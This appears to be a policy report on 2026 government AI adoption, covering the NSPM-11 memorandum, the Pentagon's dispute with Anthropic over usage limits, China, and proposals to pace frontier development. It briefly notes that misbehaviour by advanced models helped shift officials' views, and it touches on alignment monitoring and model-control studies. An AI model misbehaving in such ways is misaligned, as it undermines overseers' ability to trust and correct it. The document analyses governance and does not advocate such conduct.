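Commanders have their own reasons for caution, since a weapon that misidentifies targets can hit their troops. Competitive pressure is therefore most likely to weaken safeguards that mainly protect other people, such as foreign civilians or citizens under surveillance.

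### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and the accompanying guidance. Trump complained that earlier governments had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and come to depend on single suppliers, while America's competitors deployed military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The White House had given domestic reasons for civilian adoption, but here it cited rivals' use of AI as a reason to use more, although the public text offers no examples.

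The memorandum's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that the newest models from several vendors arrive quickly and staff no longer have weaker tools than the public. Officials also had to plan secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems". These orders tie use to the newest models more tightly than the civilian programme does, because an agency that used only last year's models would not be complying.

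The adaptation pillar is more flexible. Agencies may use commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers, and should choose technology "optimized for their intended use". This allows them to use a small model in a drone and a cheap one for payroll.

Assurance requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has an obvious reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a tool in the middle of a battle. But it also prevents a developer from disabling a system as a last resort if the developer discovers a dangerous fault, or a use it considers indefensible, and the government disagrees.

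As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the four pillars. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the pillars to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

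The accountability provision makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It also forbids censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because it covers only surveillance that the law or the agency's own rules already forbid.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and told it to review the policy every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the version in force when he signed to January 2023. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, said that year that the policy aimed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. Tan (2026) wrote in July,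 in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

A policy that the defense secretary can rewrite every year is a weaker safeguard than a law. A Senate committee approved autonomous-weapons rules as part of the annual defense bill. The rules would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like either.

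### More cautious or less?

Readers of the memorandum disagree about which way it moves policy. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it removes protections. The Biden administration had published a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC found nothing comparable in its replacement. It also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, even though the Constitution protects noncitizens in the United States too.

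EPIC published this four days after the signing. Trump had also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September. These could restore some of the missing detail. But the public can't check limits in a classified annex, and neither can a rival government that might have found them reassuring.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published by the Arms Control Association, sees the US government becoming more careful. He cites the testing requirements, the surveillance ban and a 2 June executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before their release. He thinks misbehaviour by advanced models and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, helped change minds.

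EPIC and Klare can both be right because EPIC compares the memorandum with Biden's policy, while Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 directives. Trump's government may be more cautious than it was in its first year and still have fewer written limits than Biden's. Klare's case is weak where he counts protection against contractors "with their own agendas" as a restraint, because this protection restrains the suppliers and leaves the military freer.

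*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes mixed assessments from two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the White House is treating both speed and safeguards as requirements. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the autonomous-weapons directive under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in the policy itself, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

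His doubt matters more than the wording, since testing takes staff and time. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 percent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, so the figures need some care. If they are roughly right, the Pentagon, like the Agriculture Department, has more AI to check and too few people to check it.

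### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which led to two lawsuits, is the best available test of whether a drive to adopt AI can weaken a developer's own restrictions. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic.

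American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

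That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Hegseth made the demand part of the adoption drive on 9 January 2026, when he ordered officials in his AI strategy for the department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

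Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that a better model might remove. On surveillance, he worried that AI makes possible uses that existing law wasn't written to address. Promising to stay within the law doesn't resolve that concern, and a better model would make the problem worse.

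On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

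The Pentagon's best argument is about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack has good reason to reject such an arrangement. There is also a democratic case for having elected officials, rather than a company, decide how the armed forces fight.

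Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what the department asks it, so the restrictions existed only in the contract. This contradicted Michael's warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law. The majority held that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of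 restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse expected the court to agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The adoption drive weakened Anthropic's restrictions, since the company gave up most of them during the talks. It kept the last two, but these did little to limit the Pentagon once it turned to other suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised such concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the department. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor.

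The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The ban on contractors was a far greater threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Unlike a hospital, which can only take its own business elsewhere, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can also try to take away the supplier's other customers.

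In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, the appeals court also cited evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing, including Amodei's remark to employees that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. A developer with millions of other customers can afford to refuse, but a smaller one that depends on defence work probably couldn't, and the appeals court's ruling gives it another reason to give in. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

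The dispute is much weaker evidence about race framing. In the statements and memoranda that Lin quotes, officials complained about Anthropic's attitude and who controls military decisions, but did not mention China. The United States was also in an active military conflict, which creates urgency even without a race.

It is better evidence of how much the government wants the newest model. On 17 April, less than two months after the ban, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it. Lin took this as a sign that officials didn't believe their own warnings. It also suggests that the government will set aside a serious quarrel to get a strong enough model.

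The June memorandum turned part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Nguyen thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what that system may lawfully do. Anthropic had no technical power to block a use, so the rule against vendors blocking uses would apply to its restrictions only if officials counted a contract term as such a power. Given what happened in February, they might well do so.

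### What is known about China's armed forces

None of the six fields in China's AI+ initiative is military, so the country's best-known adoption drive reveals little about its armed forces. Outsiders have had to rely on purchasing notices and research papers. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that military units and state-owned defence firms had awarded in 2020, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. However, contracts don't show whether soldiers use the systems, and public notices leave out secret purchases.

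In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military intelligence tool, ChatBIT, from an older version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. If the Chinese military can build tools this way, it can adopt AI without China having the best model. But a research project is far from being a tool in daily use, and the finding is at least two years old.

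Trump's statement that competitors use military AI with little human oversight may rest on secret information that is better than the public evidence. But the same memorandum told the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI "applications and uses" a priority for collection, which suggests that officials want to know more than they do. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thinks Beijing may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hope. He is judging what Chinese developers can build, not what the Chinese army has put into service.

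This uncertainty probably pushes official estimates upwards, because an analyst who underestimates an enemy may be blamed for a defeat. Overestimating an enemy costs taxpayers some money, as happened with Japan's computers in the 1980s. Chinese analysts also have to guess about American forces, although they have more to read. One analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats NSPM-11 more as an attempt to redefine the US government's relationship with frontier AI companies than as a plan for using more AI. The Chinese military may not share this fairly calm reading.

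### Talks on restraint

The US and Chinese leaders have at least discussed limits. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, which Thorbecke (2026) quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, referred to the two countries keeping AI "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention weapons.

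In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The 2026 agreement, if it exists in the form Bessent described, would cover far more. It would also be much harder to check. A person who approves hundreds of targets an hour on an AI system's advice takes part in each decision, at least formally, and no foreign inspector is there to see how long each approval takes.

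On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a larger group of governments decided at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

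A ban on autonomous weapons could have little effect if it defined them too narrowly. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that a weapon should count only if it had several features at once, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would barely restrict them.

Even a nonbinding text could help a cautious defence ministry by giving it a common standard to cite when rivals or its own generals press it to hurry. The Pentagon isn't waiting for such a text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are already working to early deadlines for the new command and want it operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish.

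## Can a government promote AI use without promoting frontier scaling?

Separating AI adoption from frontier scaling means promoting adoption in ways that don't also speed up scaling. This is easier to judge for one measure at a time than for a whole programme. For example, paying for nurses to learn how to use an AI note-taker does almost nothing for anyone's next training run, but helping a company build a data centre with 100,000 chips, on the grounds that hospitals need computing power, may do a great deal.

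### Four questions for each measure

A measure that promotes AI use could intensify the race in four main ways. It could require the newest model, add compute that developers can train on, pay frontier developers, or lead a rival government to read it as a threat.

| Measure | Needs the newest model? | Adds training compute? | Pays frontier developers? | Threatens a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
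| Skills training | No | No | Slightly, if trainees later buy subscriptions | Hardly |
| Sector standards | No | No | Slightly, if buyers gain confidence | No, and a rival can copy them |
| Sandboxes | No | No | Slightly | Hardly |
| Staff access to frontier models | Yes | No, and it uses up some chips | Yes | Mainly when the staff are soldiers or spies |
| Open-weight models | No | Only if the state pays to train them | Usually not | Mainly when other countries adopt them |
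| Data-centre permits | No | Yes | Indirectly, by making compute cheaper | Possibly, if the sites are very large |
| National model projects | They try to build something close to it | Yes | They pay companies that hope to become frontier developers | Only if the model gets near the frontier |

A government shouldn't reject a measure just because it helps frontier developers in one way. At recent growth rates, 5 percent more revenue would let a developer reach its next increase in compute only about two weeks sooner, so a state can tolerate small payments. Extra training compute matters more, because the chips last for years and a developer can usually outbid a hospital for them.

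Skills training does well on all four questions, but people may still argue for it in race terms. In CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption*, Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl propose that American colleges set up "AI Adoption Accelerators". These would teach young people to install AI at local businesses, then place them there through course projects, internships or jobs. Trainees would work with technology already on sale. Participating colleges would receive more money for the overheads of their federally funded research.

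Goel and Pearl want this partly because they see little evidence that industries are finding uses for AI fast enough to sustain the spending on data centres. If the accelerators succeeded, they would help sustain that spending. Goel and Pearl also cite China's 90 percent target for 2030, which the State Council never properly defined, as a reason for Washington to hurry. China's adoption drive has alarmed people in the United States, but they are mostly asking for more adoption in response.

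Open-weight models are harder to judge, because anyone can download them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how much publication adds to what different groups can do. Each group might get an equivalent model by another route, such as theft or a foreign release, and λ is the rate at which this happens. If the model is worth q to a group, then at time t publication has left the group better off, on average, by

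q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as a hostile intelligence service, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the people who maintain free software. A year after publication, the adversaries are better off by 39 percent of the model's full value and the defenders by 50 percent. Petty criminals gain nearly the full value because they have hardly any other route to such a model. Nobody can recall the files once they are published. Depending on the numbers, the best choice can be to publish the model, keep it closed, or give defenders a head start.

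The age of the model matters most in an adoption drive. A ministry that helps factories install a two-year-old open model gives a rival state next to nothing, because the rival almost certainly has something as good already. Paying developers to improve the strongest open models is a different policy, even if officials also call it adoption.

Data-centre permits are the worst of the common measures for promoting AI use without promoting frontier scaling, but a government could grant them on better terms. A fast track for small sites near users would favour adoption, because such sites are poorly suited to training a leading model. An owner could still move customers to the small sites and free its large ones for research. A government could reveal this switch, though not prevent it, by offering fast permits only to owners who publish how much of their compute goes to training, much as Anthropic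 has proposed that developers do.

### An early start or a late rush

The most developed case for early government adoption comes from Vaintrob. In April 2025 she reported that private-sector job advertisements in the US were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. She expected the gap to grow because companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use it better, while federal agencies have old computer systems, scattered data and staff who gain little by taking risks. If AI progress speeds up, an agency that stays two years behind will fall further behind in ability every year.

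Vaintrob worries that regulators with weak tools won't be able to check what AI companies tell them or respond to a fast-moving crisis. Companies that use AI heavily could also gain influence at the expense of elected officials. Influence could shift within the government too, since the Defense Department held 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts and most civilian agencies had little expertise.

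Her most distinctive argument is that pressure to automate will probably keep rising, so an agency that resists it for years may give in all at once, perhaps after an embarrassing failure. By then, AI systems will be more capable and more dangerous to deploy without proper tests. The agency would have no experienced staff to run the project, and fewer companies may sell these systems, which would weaken its bargaining position. An agency that starts earlier can make its mistakes on simpler tools and put some of the savings into safeguards.

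She also warns that early adoption could intensify a race through money and alarm, and that even steady use could backfire if officials stopped noticing the risks. She therefore rejects a general push for either speed or caution, and points out that no single mechanism controls adoption across the federal government anyway.

Vaintrob prefers measures that make adoption both faster and safer:

- Agencies should pay technical staff competitive salaries and repair their data and computer systems.
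- They should accept one another's security approvals, so that a supplier doesn't have to start again with each agency.
- Rules should distinguish clearly between low-risk and high-risk uses.
- Safeguards should be few, easy to follow and automatic where possible, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis.
- The government should test advanced models itself, and look for ways to keep its interests as a buyer apart from its decisions as a regulator.
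- Officials should avoid treating AI as mainly military and look for uses that benefit other countries too.

She would start with agencies that will have to deal with AI's effects, such as the standards institute, the cybersecurity agency and the office that enforces export controls. She adds that if the government never catches up, independent auditors or institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands might have to do some of its work. In case the government rushes to adopt AI late, she recommends preparing tools and procedures in advance, along with expert teams that agencies could borrow at short notice.

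Most of Vaintrob's plan easily passes the four questions, because better salaries and databases don't need a new model or help anyone train one. But she is writing about frontier systems in particular, and the part of her plan that would ensure key agencies have access to them in an emergency does tie the government to frontier AI.

Critics object that revenue from federal contracts helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner. Vaintrob thinks this effect is small because private customers and investors matter much more. The arithmetic supports her, since a $200 million contract would speed OpenAI up by a day or two.

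Dependence is a more serious objection. A government that can't work without a company's AI may hesitate to restrict that company, just as it would struggle to ban Microsoft Office if it turned out to be dangerous. Vaintrob expects this problem to be worse if agencies lack in-house expertise or rely on one supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers evidence for both sides. Officials were soon discussing Mythos with the company they had banned, but they had also found another supplier within hours.

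Some critics also think that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence, and that putting chatbots in federal offices won't change that. This seems right but incomplete, because a government needs both. A law that requires safety tests achieves little if no official can tell whether a company ran them properly.

Vaintrob offers arguments but no data for her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a rush. There was a partial test in June 2026, when President Trump gave several agencies 30 days to act on cyber defence, partly by expanding AI tools for it. Anthropic had revealed two months earlier how good Mythos was at finding security flaws. This looks like the kind of rush she predicted. However, federal agencies had been adopting AI for years without building up the expertise that she expects to make adoption safe, and some had lost specialists in the staff cuts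 of 2025. Starting early does little good if the government doesn't keep its experts.

### Countries without a leading developer

Countries with no leading AI developer could buy or download the models they need. If even these countries end up funding their own models, promoting AI use without promoting frontier scaling may be harder in practice than the four questions suggest.

The European Commission published its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025, backed by about €1 billion. It covers ten industries and the public sector, and encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems. Small firms can get advice from a network of local centres. Most of the strategy promotes ordinary adoption, but it also includes an initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together on frontier AI. Six months earlier, the Commission had announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five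 "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips for developing and training very large models. Private investors are expected to provide part of that money, so the two budgets aren't strictly comparable, but the Commission clearly expects model-building to cost far more than its adoption strategy.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 also combines the two aims. The government agreed to test AI in public services and extend the tools that worked. It also agreed to expand public research compute twentyfold by 2030 and to create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would seek a British stake in frontier AI. Seeking a stake costs less than building a national model, since the state can back several companies without matching OpenAI's spending.

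In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams to build Korean models that would perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped the team led by the internet company Naver, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry objected to the component because it wanted a model that didn't depend on foreign technology, though a hospital in Seoul using the model would have no reason to care where the component came from.

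India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years for skills, data, applications, shared chips and Indian models. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build one of the models and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, over 400 times as many.

All these governments supported AI developers as well as users, but their support for developers doesn't seem to have resulted from their push for adoption. India approved both kinds of support in a single decision. Japan began subsidising compute for domestic model developers in early 2024, more than a year before it passed a law to promote AI research and use. The governments probably supported developers mainly because they feared depending on American or Chinese suppliers. India also wanted models that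 worked well in its own languages.

Adoption can strengthen a government's fear of losing access to foreign models. A country that runs its tax office on a foreign model has more to lose if the supplier cuts it off, so a successful adoption drive could make it easier to justify building a national model later.

These projects have added little to frontier scaling so far. A country that aims for 95 percent of the best model's performance is following the frontier, and pushes it forward only if its work alarms those ahead of it or teaches them something. Even a European gigafactory would have only about as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, although its chips would be newer and more powerful.

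A rich country can also promote AI use without promoting frontier scaling. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen. The makers of Uganda's Sunflower had done much the same. Singapore got a model that suited its region without paying for the most expensive stage of training, though it accepted some dependence on Alibaba's work.

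### Slowing the frontier while use continues

A government could also let AI adoption continue while restricting frontier development directly. Customers' money would still reach frontier developers, but this would matter less because a rule would limit how the developers could spend it.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some who build frontier models, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would come before any slowdown, because governments can't enforce a limit they can't check.

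In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One reason Amodei gave was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. He wasn't asking anyone to use less AI. He still thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

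*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law and a list of steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

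Of these ideas, the wait is the most useful for separating AI use from frontier scaling. It would restrict what researchers do with a new model, while hospitals and tax offices could keep using the models they already have. Some of the chips could serve those users during the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days is also much longer than the roughly two weeks that a developer might gain from 5 percent more revenue. The two periods aren't equivalent, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Even so, one such rule could plausibly slow the frontier more than a large adoption drive would speed it up.

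The US government has adopted nothing so strong.

| Document | What it asks for | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | International work on tools to pace automated AI development | Nobody |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Slower capability gains, and a law for frontier developers | Nobody, though Anthropic has taken voluntary steps |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Government access to the strongest models before wider release | Federal agencies; developers choose whether to take part |
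| Executive order of 29 September 2026 | "Super intelligence" as the official term for AI | Federal agencies |
| Industry accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies, with no legal penalty |

### The June order

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

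The developer may also decline. The order states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licences or approvals for new models. It also doesn't stop a developer from training its next model during the 30 days, so it can delay a release slightly without slowing frontier scaling. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process were still confidential.

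Trump used the same order to promote AI use. He told the cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations may need the newest models because their attackers may have them, so trying to promote AI use without promoting frontier scaling isn't sensible in such cases.

Early access helps defenders only if they can act on it in time. In Commey's model, selected defenders get a model first, but they have a real head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find an equivalent and before the model becomes public. The chance of this is

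μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which adversaries find an equivalent, and τ is the length of the window in years. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so that μ is 4 a year, and λ is 0.95 as before. A window of 30 days then gives them a 27 percent chance of being ready in time, and a window of 90 days gives them 57 percent.

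The comparison matters because the draft order of May 2026 had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The model fits the order only loosely, since the 30 days come before release to partners, not to the public, but it still suggests that the shorter period leaves much less time to fix anything. Rivals' progress can reduce the useful time further. Klare reports that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, already had abilities like those of Mythos or would soon have them.

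Trump had refused to sign the May draft. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to PBS, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. This is better evidence that race framing can weaken safeguards than the campaign against state AI laws, because Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for delaying a safeguard that applied to frontier developers, then signed a weaker version.

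Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, so China was not necessarily the reason (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The safeguard was voluntary in both versions. But PBS adds that some people in the industry had expected a review longer than 30 days, so Trump may have given up more than the companies required.

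### The September accord

On 29 September, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

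The signatories did not agree to limit how capable their models become or how quickly they improve. An auditor might find a problem that takes one developer months to fix, but the accord doesn't require the others to wait. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility. On the same day, Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, and signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that changed AI's official name. Only the website was likely to change the number of people using AI, and none of the three announcements slowed frontier scaling.

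Stronger measures may follow. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, with Sacks among its members. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) adds that its members commissioned a study of risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. The report is due in February 2027.

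### The cost of slowing alone

Trump's concern about the American lead would apply more strongly to a compulsory wait. If American developers made no progress for 60 to 90 days while their Chinese rivals continued, they would lose between half and three quarters of a four-month lead, about how far the best open-weight models trailed in June 2026. The actual loss would be smaller because American researchers would still be working with older models, and rivals who copy American models would have less to copy.

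On these numbers, the United States could wait alone once or twice, but not every time a much stronger model appeared. Waiting regularly would require Chinese developers to wait as well, and each government would need a way to check that the other's developers were complying.

How much losing the lead would harm a country depends on whether Ding or his critics are right about national power. If his critics are right, Amodei's wait would interrupt the automated research that could make a lead grow. So the governments with the most reason to want such a rule would also be the most afraid to adopt it alone.

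Customers also put pressure on developers to keep releasing better models. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so if it slowed down alone, it could lose many customers to OpenAI. A rule that slowed all frontier developers would largely remove this pressure, because customers would have no newer American model to switch to. Governments can also avoid adding to the pressure by buying models that suit each task and keeping them for a couple of years. But they can't do much about private demand for better models, such as from a software firm that wants an agent that makes fewer mistakes.

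### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by winning rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

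Sacks has a point. Outside tests and risk assessments could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and would take a much bigger share of the small developer's income. A rule that slowed every developer equally would also help the leader stay ahead.

Karpf is suspicious of Amodei for a similar reason. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. Karpf concludes that AI companies shouldn't police themselves, whereas Sacks welcomed an accord that leaves them to do so. If the worry is that companies will write rules to suit themselves, self-regulation gives them more freedom to do so than a law would.

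The charge also fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A waiting period before using a much stronger model in research would slow the leading developer most, because it would have such a model first. Government power to block risky training would apply to Anthropic as much as to any other developer. Testing requirements are more open to abuse, but Congress could exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier and have public officials, rather than the companies, choose the testers.
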